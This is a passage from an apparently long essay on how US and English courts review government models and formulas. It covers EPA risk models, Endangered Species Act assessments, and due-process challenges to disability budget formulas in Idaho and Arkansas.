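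McGarity and Wagner list several scholars who thought the court had overreached and one, Cass Sunstein, who praised the decision. The Commission argued in a press release that the court had wrongly demanded precise estimates of cancer and that a second animal study closely corroborated the first. The critics seem right about the rats. The court gave no calculation to support its claim, and in a group of 240 rats with about 100 cancers, chance alone would rarely move the count by 20. The court's objection to the homes is stronger, because the Commission never explained why it had not tested homes chosen at random.

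*Gulf South* is a poor guide to what most courts will do. The Commission's statute required "substantial evidence", which the Fifth Circuit treats as a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review, and also required the Commission to weigh the risk against the cost of a ban. Many other courts have let agencies assume that cancer in laboratory animals is relevant to people.

### A gas model for a solid

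EPA lost a clearer case over MDI, a chemical used to make foams and coatings. Congress had listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and EPA had to decide which of them posed a high risk even in small quantities. EPA modeled a single hypothetical pollutant rather than each one on the list. It assumed that a gas at 20°C left a 10-meter chimney at a rate of ten tons a year, and calculated a nearby concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter of air.

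EPA then used that figure for all 189 pollutants. A chemical could go on the high-risk list if 5.02 was at least ten times the concentration that EPA thought a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. For MDI that concentration was 0.05 micrograms, so the model put exposure at about 100 times that level.

But MDI is a solid at 20°C, as the Chemical Manufacturers Association told EPA. The association added that MDI tends not to evaporate and usually spreads as fine particles, which would settle quickly. EPA replied that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures, so it would behave like a gas. The record showed that MDI is still solid at 37°C. EPA responded to the point about particles only by saying that it "still believes" the model was appropriate.

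EPA had also dropped its proposed "reality check," which would have kept a chemical off the list unless at least one plant reported releasing more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small plants did not report their emissions. It then dismissed as irrelevant the association's evidence that no plant released that much MDI.

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down the listing in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg. Much of the opinion defends simple models. Ginsburg reasons that a model is useful because it leaves things out, and that an agency need not justify it again for every chemical, even where the fit is imperfect. The agency loses only if the model has no rational relationship to what it models. In Ginsburg's example, people who assume that a fish comes from the sea will predict that it dies in an aquarium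 without salt water, but they should give up the assumption if they learn that this fish comes from a lake.

The association's other complaint about fit failed. The model assumed pollution came from one chimney, whereas the association said MDI mostly escapes from many points around a factory. EPA admitted its assumption tends to exaggerate exposure. But most plants release most of these pollutants from a single point, and the association had no specific evidence that MDI was different. EPA would have lost the case anyway, because the only health effect it had found for MDI was nose irritation, and it had said it would list only chemicals with serious effects.

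Ginsburg added that judges will examine an agency's response to specific evidence of poor fit more closely if the agency applies its model inflexibly. The opinion cites *McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas*, a 1988 D.C. Circuit decision, for this point. In that case, a steel company had asked EPA to remove its waste from the hazardous waste list. EPA refused, using a model that predicted groundwater contamination from the quantity of waste and the chemicals seeping out of it. EPA had never put the model through notice and comment, and argued that it did not have to because the model was only a policy statement.

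The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because EPA had shown "almost no readiness to re-examine" the model's basic propositions. The model was in practice a binding rule, so EPA should have given the public a chance to comment on it. EPA had mentioned the model in earlier proceedings, but so briefly that the company had little warning. EPA had also replied to the company's criticisms, but the court thought the replies showed a "closed mind".

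EPA was not unusual in this. *Misunderstanding Models* (2010) describes a pervasive tendency in US regulation to treat models as "truth machines". *McLouth* makes that habit legally risky, and the risk probably extends to an agency whose staff routinely accept a language model's answers. An agency can call its model a mere aid to judgment only if it is willing to depart from the model's results.

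### One laboratory test, three kinds of waste

The D.C. Circuit considered several times whether a laboratory test for toxic waste fit the case before it. The test is a simple model of a badly run disposal site. It assumes that someone dumps the waste in an ordinary municipal landfill, where acidic liquid seeps through it and washes out toxic chemicals.

In 1993 the court accepted this worst case in general, because the waste statute supported caution. But according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Edison Elec. Inst. v. EPA* (1993), it found that EPA had not justified using the test on waste from mineral processing and electric utilities, and it remanded those parts of the rule. For the mineral waste, according to McGarity and Wagner, EPA needed only "some factual support" for thinking that the waste could plausibly go to municipal landfills, or evidence that it met similar conditions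 somewhere else. EPA did not have to show that the waste usually went to such landfills, but it had offered neither kind of support.

Five years later, small aluminum manufacturers challenged EPA's use of the test on spent potliner, a byproduct of making aluminum. EPA was using it to check whether companies had treated this waste well enough to bury it. The test assumes an imaginary municipal landfill, which is reasonable when nobody knows where waste will end up. But EPA knew that all the potliner went to one disposal site, which took no other waste and was chemically different from a municipal landfill. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998) reports that the court held EPA's use of the test arbitrary.

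McGarity and Wagner think EPA lost mainly because it did not respond to comments about these differences. The court repeated that a model need not fit every application perfectly, but said an agency must give a "full analytical defense" when someone challenges the model. Judge Leventhal had used almost the same words in 1977 about the natural gas model.

By 2000 EPA had repaired its case on mineral waste with a report in which eyewitnesses described mining waste in municipal landfills. The witnesses could not document what the waste contained or who had handled it, but the D.C. Circuit (2000) found the report sufficient. EPA had shown only that mining waste sometimes went to municipal landfills, as the test assumed, and had not changed the test.

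In the same case, EPA lost on waste from plants that once manufactured gas, so the court upheld the rule in part and vacated it in part, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. EPA* (2000). No one had produced this waste for more than 40 years, so companies would dispose of it only when they cleaned up old sites. EPA had no concrete evidence that anyone was taking it to municipal landfills, whereas the court had accepted weak evidence for the mining waste.

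### A forecast that looked wrong before it began

In 2004 the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA computer forecast that it had found inadequately explained three years earlier. Power plants release nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and blow across state lines. To set limits for 2007, EPA had to predict how much fuel the plants in each state would burn that year. It started from the actual figure for 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, and multiplied it by a growth rate from a large model of the electricity industry. EPA had derived that rate from the model's results for 2001 to 2010 but applied it to a period that began in 1995 or 1996.

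In two 2001 decisions, both called *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit sent EPA's growth rates for fuel use back to the agency. The judges thought EPA's method might be reasonable, but EPA had never explained why it chose that method, even when evidence suggested that the results were wrong. In Michigan and West Virginia, plants were already burning more fuel in 1998 than EPA had predicted for 2007, and EPA had not explained why their fuel use should fall.

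EPA kept the same growth rates but explained them more fully, as the D.C. Circuit describes in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). EPA said it knew of no other forecast that covered every state with consistent assumptions, and that most of the years in the model overlapped with the years it needed. It also said that adding the earlier years would have cost more and required simplifying other parts of the model, which would have made the model less accurate. EPA also published historical data showing that fuel use had sometimes declined for several years in a row.

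The facts had also changed in EPA's favor. Fuel use fell in both states between 1998 and 2001, and Michigan's dropped to 8.7% below the forecast for 2007. The judges upheld the growth rates, saying that the evidence against them had "greatly diminished". EPA was partly lucky, because the judges might have found its explanation for choosing those years much less convincing if Michigan's fuel use had kept rising, even though the explanation did not depend on it.

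The court also excused a procedural error by EPA, which had added 15 documents to the record without inviting comments on them. Under the Clean Air Act, the challengers had to show a substantial likelihood that the error had significantly changed the rule. They failed to show this because the only evidence they said they would have submitted was about nuclear power in Illinois, and EPA already had it.

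The challengers also raised new objections to EPA's forecast of electricity demand and to the way it divided regional results among the states. The court refused to consider these objections because nobody had raised them when EPA adopted the method or in the first lawsuit. EPA had discussed both subjects in its reply to comments, but the judges did not think this reopened them. If it had, challengers could provoke an agency into answering a late objection and then sue over the answer.

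### Who has to prove what

McGarity and Wagner reviewed the lawsuits and found that in most of these cases, the burden moved from one side to the other as the dispute went on. Their review deals mainly with EPA models that predict something about the natural world and leaves out economic models.

The agency begins by describing its model and explaining its assumptions. If nobody objects during the comment period, the model will probably survive in court. A challenger who objects must offer specific evidence that the model fails in that case. Courts usually reject an argument that the model merely could be more accurate, especially if the challenger offers no better one. In one of the *Appalachian Power* cases, for instance, challengers complained that EPA's air model ignored the shorter chimneys of some industrial plants. They did not show how much difference this made, so the court did not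 require EPA to defend the model on that point.

Once a challenger has good evidence, the burden shifts to the agency to show, with evidence rather than speculation, that the model still makes sense for the case. McGarity and Wagner suggest three ways to do this when real-world facts seem to contradict a prediction. The agency can collect its own facts, as EPA did for the mining waste, explain why there is no real contradiction, or explain why the contradiction does not matter. If the agency does one of these and the experts still disagree, judges normally defer to the agency.

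Judges defer to agencies more on a model's data than on whether the model fits the case. Challengers rarely win by attacking the data, but they often win if they have convincing evidence that the model does not fit their case. This is probably because a dispute over data tends to set one expert's judgment against another's, while a judge needs little expertise to see that a model designed for gases may not suit a solid.

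McGarity and Wagner's review found that in almost every successful challenge to an EPA model, someone had made a plausible and well-documented criticism and EPA had given an "unhelpful and nonspecific" answer. Judges are not supposed to settle scientific questions themselves, but they can compare what each side put in the record. An agency that only restates its belief in the model loses because all the evidence is on the other side. Ginsburg thought that EPA's second reply about MDI added nothing to its defense, except perhaps a hint that EPA would hold its position whatever the facts were.

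An agency's reply to criticism can be short and still satisfy a court. In a 1997 case about water pollution in the Great Lakes, EPA had relied on a laboratory study of how much mercury fish absorb from water. Industry groups objected that the fish had also taken in mercury through their food. EPA conceded this but answered that the food was unlikely to absorb much mercury before the fish ate it. The D.C. Circuit held that EPA had considered the criticism and answered it rationally, and that "nothing more is required".

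By contrast, admitting a problem without addressing it does not help an agency. In a 1994 case about spreading sewage sludge on land, EPA acknowledged that people apply heat-dried sludge at a significantly different rate from other kinds. The court set EPA's standards aside because the agency still used a general estimate for all kinds without adequately explaining why.

McGarity and Wagner treat several rulings that do not follow the pattern as outliers, probably including *Gulf South* and the Lake Erie case, so the pattern looks neater than the full set of decisions. They concede that an agency can do very little about judges who are determined to rule against it. They add that outlier rulings that demand more scientific support than exists effectively punish an agency for admitting what it doesn't know. EPA has sometimes reacted by concealing the weaknesses of its models, and has then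 lost before more typical judges because it had left important parts of those models unexplained.

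## How closely courts examine models now, 2005 to 2026

In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit said it gives an agency an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, particularly on statistics and modeling. The court still rejects a model only if it has no rational relationship to the data or is too simple to support the agency's conclusions. But the judges also promise to examine each step of the analysis. In recent cases, agencies have won with crude models and disputed data when they had answered the objections, and have lost over a single bad assumption or a missing explanation.

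### Flawed models and shortcuts that survived

In 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened. It reasoned that the bears depend on sea ice, that the ice is shrinking and that climate change will shrink it further. Nobody disputed those findings in the appeal. The U.S. Geological Survey had also given the Service two models of the bear population. One applied the current density of bears to the area of ice that climate models predicted. The other was a network of causes linked by probabilities, which included other pressures on the bears.

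Safari Club International, the state of Alaska and others argued that both models were defective. The first assumed that the density of bears would never change, which the Geological Survey itself called "almost certainly not valid". The Service had described the second as an early prototype that needed more work. The Service answered that it had published the modeling report for comment, admitted the flaws and used the models only to confirm "the general direction and magnitude" of a decline it had already forecast from other evidence, such as the decline already under way among the bears of western Hudson Bay, near the southern edge of the species' range.

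The D.C. Circuit accepted this answer in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013). It did not ask how much support a model with an invalid assumption can give a conclusion. An agency that used a language model only to double-check its staff's conclusion could cite this case, but its other evidence would probably have to justify the decision on its own.

EPA relied more heavily on a shortcut in a 2021 rule about ozone that blows across state lines. It had to finish before a July deadline and needed to know which monitoring sites would exceed the limit of 75 parts per billion that year. It had measurements from 2016 and had already run a photochemical model, which simulates air pollution, for 2023. It estimated the 2021 levels by drawing a straight line between the two, a method called linear interpolation.

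Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site measured 81 in 2016 and the model predicted 74 for 2023. A straight line between the two falls by one a year and gives 76 for 2021, just over the limit. If ozone fell faster in the early years, the site might already meet the limit in 2021, and states upwind of it might escape the rule. The Midwest Ozone Group, an association of companies and trade groups, called the method a "mathematical and analytical shortcut" that produced overly high estimates.

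EPA replied that it had built its projections on the kind of model the group preferred. It had also checked them against a sensitivity analysis of expected emissions and a separate estimate based on power plants' past emissions, and the results agreed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Midwest Ozone Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The group had data suggesting that the shortcut gave higher figures, but it had not shown that a better method would have changed which states EPA regulated.

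### Rival analyses of the same data

*Huntsman* was a harder test because the challengers had a competing model with a drastically different result. Factories use ethylene oxide, a gas, to make antifreeze and plastics. In 2020 EPA tightened its limits for certain chemical plants after calculating that the most exposed neighbors had a lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally considers acceptable. EPA calculated that risk by multiplying the neighbors' estimated exposure by a figure for the gas's cancer risk, which it had spent eighteen years developing.

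To produce that figure, EPA first chose a federal study of workers exposed to the gas at sterilizing plants and fitted several possible curves relating exposure to cancer. It compared the curves using two statistics that measured fit over the whole curve. Because EPA cared most about low exposures, it also plotted the curves to see which came closest to the data there. It chose two connected straight lines, steep at low exposures and flatter at high ones, and used them to calculate the risk to the public. Texas's environmental agency preferred a single shallow line, which gave a risk about 3,000 times lower.

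The manufacturers accused EPA of "simply eyeballing" the data. EPA pointed to its statistical measures and its outside science advisers, who had supported the visual check. The manufacturers also cited a "reality check" by Texas, which had used EPA's model to predict lymphoid cancer deaths among the same workers. The model predicted significantly more deaths than had occurred.

EPA answered that people with jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, and that Texas had not allowed enough for this. Texas had adjusted for a difference of 15% to 16%, but the data indicated 22% to 28%. If general-population death rates implied 100 deaths among the workers, a 15% adjustment would lower that to 85 and a 25% adjustment to 75, so Texas's estimate would include ten deaths too many before counting any from the gas.

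The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The judges accepted that the Texas model might have advantages, but the challengers had not identified any objection that EPA failed to answer. Their briefs also did not address several of EPA's answers, including the one about healthy workers. The decision therefore partly reflects how the lawyers argued the case, and it did not settle how dangerous the gas is. According to *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, EPA has since proposed to rescind the risk review in a 2024 ethylene oxide rule and has changed its position on the risk figure. Earthjustice argues that EPA has not adequately explained the change.

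A year after *Huntsman*, ranchers challenged a method of classifying birds, arguing that researchers could make it produce any result they liked. The Fish and Wildlife Service protects the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird, as an endangered subspecies. To decide whether the flycatcher is a subspecies, biologists plot a trait such as color across the species' range. A gradual slope suggests one population adapting to its surroundings, and an abrupt step suggests a separate subspecies.

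In 2015 the biologist Robert Zink reanalyzed other researchers' data and found gradual slopes. Tad Theimer and colleagues then reanalyzed the data and found steps. The Service sided with Theimer in a 91-page report, finding that Zink had graphed the genetic data incorrectly. It considered both plumage analyses reasonable but thought Theimer's methods were better suited to finding a boundary between subspecies.

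In the D.C. Circuit case *New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), ranchers argued that the method was "non-falsifiable" because the answer depended on which birds a researcher included. The court held that they had raised this too late, having relied on the same method in their own petition to the Service. It also rejected the argument itself, reasoning that every study's results depend on its data and design, and that a model that gave the same results whatever the data would be "of little use".

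The judges did not think this left researchers free to pick convenient data. They reasoned that peer review and competing studies force scientists to identify and defend their choices, and that the law requires the Service to explain which studies it finds best. By the same reasoning, a language model's dependence on its inputs is not an objection in itself, but these safeguards work only on choices that somebody can identify.

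### Assumptions that favored one side

The National Marine Fisheries Service lost a case in 2023 because it had deliberately chosen pessimistic assumptions. It had to assess whether the federal lobster fishery threatened the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained. Fishing rope entangles and kills whales, but most entanglements cannot be traced to a country, and the Service believed most deaths go unseen. Its records for 2010 to 2018 included only two deaths or serious injuries from entanglements known to have started in the United States.

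The Service filled the gaps by attributing to US fisheries half of the deaths of unknown origin and half of the estimated unseen deaths. It concluded that the lobster fishery and a related crab fishery killed about 46 whales a decade. It had announced that it would "generally select the value" that implied a higher risk to the species, and it admitted that its population model very likely overstated the chance of decline. It thought it had no choice because a 1979 congressional report referred to giving species the "benefit of the doubt".

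Lobstermen sued and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Judge Ginsburg, who had written the MDI decision 29 years earlier, held that the Endangered Species Act requires the Service to determine what is "likely", not the worst that could happen, and that a sentence in a congressional report could not change that requirement. The Service had also rejected worst-case assumptions in 2019 and had not acknowledged changing its position.

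The Service's lawyers argued that the estimates were reasonable even without the presumption in favor of whales. Ginsburg replied that the court could not know what the Service would have assumed without it. The court ordered the whale assessment vacated for the two fisheries, but left the resulting fishing restrictions in force while the Service reconsidered them.

Agencies may still make cautious assumptions where Congress asks for them, as it does when it tells EPA to set air standards with "an adequate margin of safety". The Service can also still use predictive models to assess whether a species is in jeopardy, because Ginsburg said in the whale ruling that courts would defer to predictions it makes without a presumption. *Turning Tides*, a critique in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, goes too far in arguing that the ruling prevents this. But Ginsburg also said the Service must disregard an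 effect if it cannot make a reasoned prediction about it, so the whales bear the risk when the data are poor.

The ruling implies that if an agency instructs a language model to resolve doubts in one direction, and the law does not support that instruction, the instruction could taint every judgment the model made. A court would have no obvious way to tell which answers would have been the same without it.

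### What *Loper Bright* changed

A year later the Supreme Court made misreading a statute riskier for agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether the same fisheries service could make herring boats pay up to $710 a day for observers, the Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision. Under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when the judges would have read it differently. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

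The justices did not extend this to facts. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that during the New Deal the Court often treated agencies' factual findings as binding if evidence supported them, but did not defer in the same way on questions of law. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) calls *Huntsman*, decided less than seven weeks after *Loper Bright*, a vivid illustration that deference on facts continues.

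*Huntsman* is somewhat weak evidence for this, because the judges never mentioned *Loper Bright*. King (2024), in *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown*, reports that the challengers tried to use the end of *Chevron*, but the MGKF Litigation Blog says that neither side raised *Loper Bright*. The flycatcher decision is clearer evidence, because the D.C. Circuit cited *Loper Bright* for the point that much review of agency action is deferential.

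A single model can raise both factual and legal questions. Judges defer to the Service's prediction of how many whales die in American fishing rope, but they now decide for themselves whether the law lets the agency assume the worst when it doesn't know.

### Mixed signals from the Supreme Court

The day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court blocked a federal air pollution plan because of one gap in EPA's explanation. The case, *Ohio v. EPA*, is unrelated to the 1986 Lake Erie case of the same name. EPA had written the plan for 23 states after finding their own plans for reducing ozone downwind inadequate. According to ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), EPA chose the pollution controls that would improve downwind air most cost-effectively, assuming the plan would apply to all 23 states. Court orders then took some states out of it.

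Commenters had pointed out that the best controls for 23 states might not be the best for a smaller group. EPA responded with a provision that kept the plan unchanged for the remaining states if others dropped out. According to Stoel Rives' *Ohio v. EPA*, the majority thought this provision showed that EPA had understood the concern, but not that EPA had answered it. Justice Gorsuch allowed that there might be a reason why the number of states made no difference. But he wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule," according to Roll Call.

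The Court voted five to four, with Justice Barrett writing the dissent. The majority decided only that the challengers were likely to win, according to Dykema's *Supreme Court Stays Federal Plan That Would Impose Emissions Standards on States* (2024), and it put the plan on hold while the lawsuit continued. In *Midwest Ozone*, by contrast, EPA had rerun its numbers another way and could show that the results agreed. A similar test with fewer states, published in the final rule, might have given the majority the explanation it wanted.

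The Court was more deferential in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway for Utah crude oil. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the environmental review for not examining the additional oil drilling and refining the railway might cause. The justices reversed and told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how much to study and in what detail. The ruling is compatible with *Ohio*, because an agency can have wide latitude over what to analyze and still have to answer a specific objection. *Seven County* also arose under a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to prevent them. Still, a judge inclined to examine a model closely will find more support in *Ohio* than in *Seven County*.

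### Do lawyers expect too much of models?

Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010) argue in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* that the trouble starts before a case reaches court, because legal doctrine and regulatory programs themselves habitually treat models as truth machines. In their view, a model is a simplified account of a small part of the world, built to answer a particular question with whatever data are available. It is useful for showing how things are connected and where the important uncertainties lie, but it cannot replace deliberation about policy.

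Wagner and colleagues argue that officials who expect facts from a model may reject it altogether once they see how much judgment went into it, and that interest groups can exploit the officials' confusion. Judges seem unsure too. In a British case about the health effects of crop spraying, a trial judge and an appeals court took very different approaches to the same risk assessment, which Wagner and colleagues read as a sign that the judiciary had no clear method. They also cite scientists who object to the word "validation" because a model of a natural system can never be proved true. If that is right, modelers can only partly meet a court's demand for validation.

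The D.C. Circuit's recent opinions do not fit this criticism very well. The judges in the polar bear case said that a model's imperfection alone is not a reason to send a decision back, and those in the flycatcher case understood that results depend on researchers' choices. But *Huntsman* gives the critics some support. Whether the risk was acceptable depended on EPA's figure, the risk was thousands of times lower in a rival model, and the court approved EPA's choice because the agency had explained it.

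The judges defend themselves by saying they are not statisticians. In *Midwest Ozone* the D.C. Circuit added that many agency actions involve policy choices that belong with a politically accountable branch of government. If judges chose between the Texas line and EPA's, they would be making the scientific judgment and the policy choice themselves. Wagner and colleagues also warn that most environmental programs would stop without models, which is a good reason not to strike one down for being imperfect. In *Huntsman* the judges could at least follow the agency's reasoning, because EPA had written down all four steps.

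## Scores and budget formulas that people could not check, 2008 to 2025

EPA's opponents in court were mostly companies, states and interest groups fighting rules that applied to whole industries. They could hire experts to check the agency's calculations, as one cement manufacturer did with the kiln tests. A disabled person whose care budget has fallen usually can't, and may not know that a formula set the budget. The federal Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't help people challenging a decision by a state agency or a school district. They usually argue instead that the government took something from them without giving them a fair chance to object.

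Some people wanted to know how a formula worked, some wanted to rerun it with different numbers, and others wanted to contest their own result. A government can allow one of these without allowing the others.

### Due process

The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts count a benefit as property if the law entitles a person to it. They decide what procedure is due using a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed how much a person in his position stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government.

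Eldridge lost. He could see the evidence in his file and answer it in writing before his payments stopped, and could have a full hearing afterwards. The two sides disagreed about how often officials got such cases wrong. By one count, 58.6% of the decisions appealed after a second review were reversed, but by another, only 3.3% of all decisions were. The justices did not think such statistics could settle whether the procedure was fair.

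### A model that a drug company could read but not run

English judges require a public body that consults people to do it fairly, even though they have no written constitution to apply. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. According to the legal database Casemine, NICE first recommended a group of drugs for mild to moderately severe Alzheimer's disease, then limited the recommendation to moderately severe cases. Eisai, the Japanese company that made one of the drugs, Aricept, challenged the decision.

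NICE had based its decision partly on an economic model and had given Eisai a read-only copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model estimates that an extra year of healthy life costs £35,000, and that NICE will pay up to £30,000. A company with a read-only copy can object that the model underestimates the savings on nursing homes, but it needs a copy it can run to find out whether a better estimate would bring the cost down to £30,000 or less.

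In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that NICE had to give companies a fully executable version of its economic model. The judges said that without it, companies were at a "significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model". NICE had been very open in other ways, but the judges thought this openness also showed how important the consultation was. Legal Action Group's summary, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, says the court held that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh what fairness requires.

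The court gave Eisai and the others consulted by NICE 42 days to examine the working model and comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear an appeal, and that NICE accepted that it must release working models on request. The judges had not found an error in the model. Their ruling allowed Eisai to look for one, which is useful mainly to organizations whose staff can run an economic model.

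### Idaho's budgets for disabled adults

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community. An assessor interviews the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and checks boxes on a form of about six pages. The options for help with toileting, for example, range from "independent" to "total support". Software then converts each answer into dollars.

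In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Chief Judge Lynn Winmill of the federal trial court in Idaho gave the example of a woman whose calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Anyone with the dollar figures can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula's variables, weights and starting figure, and many budgets fell, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Idaho sent people their new budgets without explaining why they were lower. Winmill ruled that this violated due process. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed because people could not prepare a response without knowing the reason.

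Idaho had proposed a notice listing several factors that might have affected a budget. Winmill rejected it because it did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*). If a language model gave an applicant a sensible list of factors that usually matter, the list would have the same defect.

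The participants' lawyers also investigated how Idaho had built the formula. Winmill's *K.W.* ruling, *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), describes what they learned. Idaho started with records from 3,512 people and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record gave a person's budget as $24 million. In the end, the software could use only 733 records.

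Winmill wrote that Idaho had lost 66% of its original sample, but Idaho kept only 733 of 3,512 records, a loss of about 79%. His figure is roughly right if the count starts after Idaho discarded the first 1,300 records. Idaho argued that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown errors and poor quality control.

Idaho's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. They had never checked how many budgets were actually too low, and they had not recalculated the formula every year, although they knew they needed to. Winmill also noted that when Idaho still let people ask for a human review of the formula's result, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they examined. That number is weaker evidence than it looks because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, a problem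 that also troubled the justices in *Mathews*.

The D.C. Circuit had accepted about the same error rate in EPA's bankruptcy formula for paper companies. But EPA was making one decision for an industry, and a mistake about one company might not have changed that decision. In Idaho every mistake could leave a disabled person without enough care, so Winmill examined whether people could get mistakes corrected.

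People mostly could not check their scores or budgets. On appeal, an official would raise a budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety". Nobody had defined that phrase, and the official did not have to give reasons for refusing. The budget also depended on scores from a copyrighted test booklet. Assessors added up answers on about 17 pages and copied the totals onto worksheets by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing.

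The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cause it substantial losses and that secrecy kept people from preparing their answers. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and decided that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed these concerns. A court order restricting use of the material, or the release of only the scoring pages and worksheets, could protect most of the publisher's interests.

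Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property. He ordered Idaho to write a plan for improving the formula and testing it regularly, but did not say how to repair it because the two sides' experts disagreed. Idaho also had to plan how to let people use the booklet in appeals, define "health and safety" and make sure each person had someone competent to help. These plans became part of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016). In a separate partial settlement, Idaho agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods.

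### A publisher that would not share its manual

Idaho chose a replacement called the Supports Intensity Scale, owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. Assessors would rate 49 items from 0 to 4 for the type of support a person needs, how often and for how long. Idaho planned a new notice that would tell people much more than before, giving them every rating, the scoring key, the hours of each service the budget assumed and the price of those hours.

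The participants' lawyers also wanted people whose budgets fell to have access to the user's manual, which tells assessors what to consider when rating each item. The association refused to let participants have it "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its website to buyers it considered qualified, without requiring proof.

In August 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let Idaho keep the manual from participants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) describes the assessment as a "black box" to anyone without the manual. That is a little imprecise, because Idaho was offering to show people most of the calculation. But Dale was right that a person might see a rating of 2 for "interacting with community members", think it should be 3, and have no way to show that the assessor had misapplied the instructions. She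 suggested releasing the manual under conditions, or giving people independent assessors who could read it and testify for them, but she did not require Idaho to give it to everyone.

The association stopped working with Idaho, which had to look for another tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. Winmill faulted Idaho for delaying the new system without asking the court for more time, and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He did not blame Idaho for choosing the association's tool. A group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three candidates, and apparently nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. Idaho was still choosing a new tool in September 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment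 tool* (2025).

### Arkansas's home-care hours

The main Arkansas case concerned what the state had told the public before it adopted a formula. Nurses had used their judgment to decide how many hours of help disabled people received at home. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to Resource Utilization Groups, a method that sorts people into groups by their answers to questions about their needs and gives everyone in a group the same fixed number of hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for some of the people affected, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most went from about eight hours of care a day to about five. Some went without food or missed treatments, according to Midpage's summary of the case.

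Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, first sued in federal court over the cut to his hours and won because the state had not adequately explained it. In January 2017 he and six others sued in state court, as Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports. They relied on Arkansas's administrative procedure law, which requires agencies to give public notice of a new rule. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

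The lawsuit also exposed errors in the formula. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a contractor had used a version that ignored problems from diabetes, and that a coding mistake had given many people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours. Griffen's ruling did not depend on these errors, so it did not require the department to fix them.

The ruling's effect was also temporary. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the department issued an emergency rule to keep using the formula and that Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding. In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court then dismissed the department's appeal as moot because the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted the ban. An agency that loses over public notice can fix that by giving proper notice of its formula, even if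 the people affected still cannot check their results.

A state can use a budget formula and still satisfy due process. In 2018 a federal judge let West Virginia introduce a new system for the people who had sued over its old one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*, the new system used clear standards to set each person's budget and let people challenge errors.

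### Houston's teacher scores

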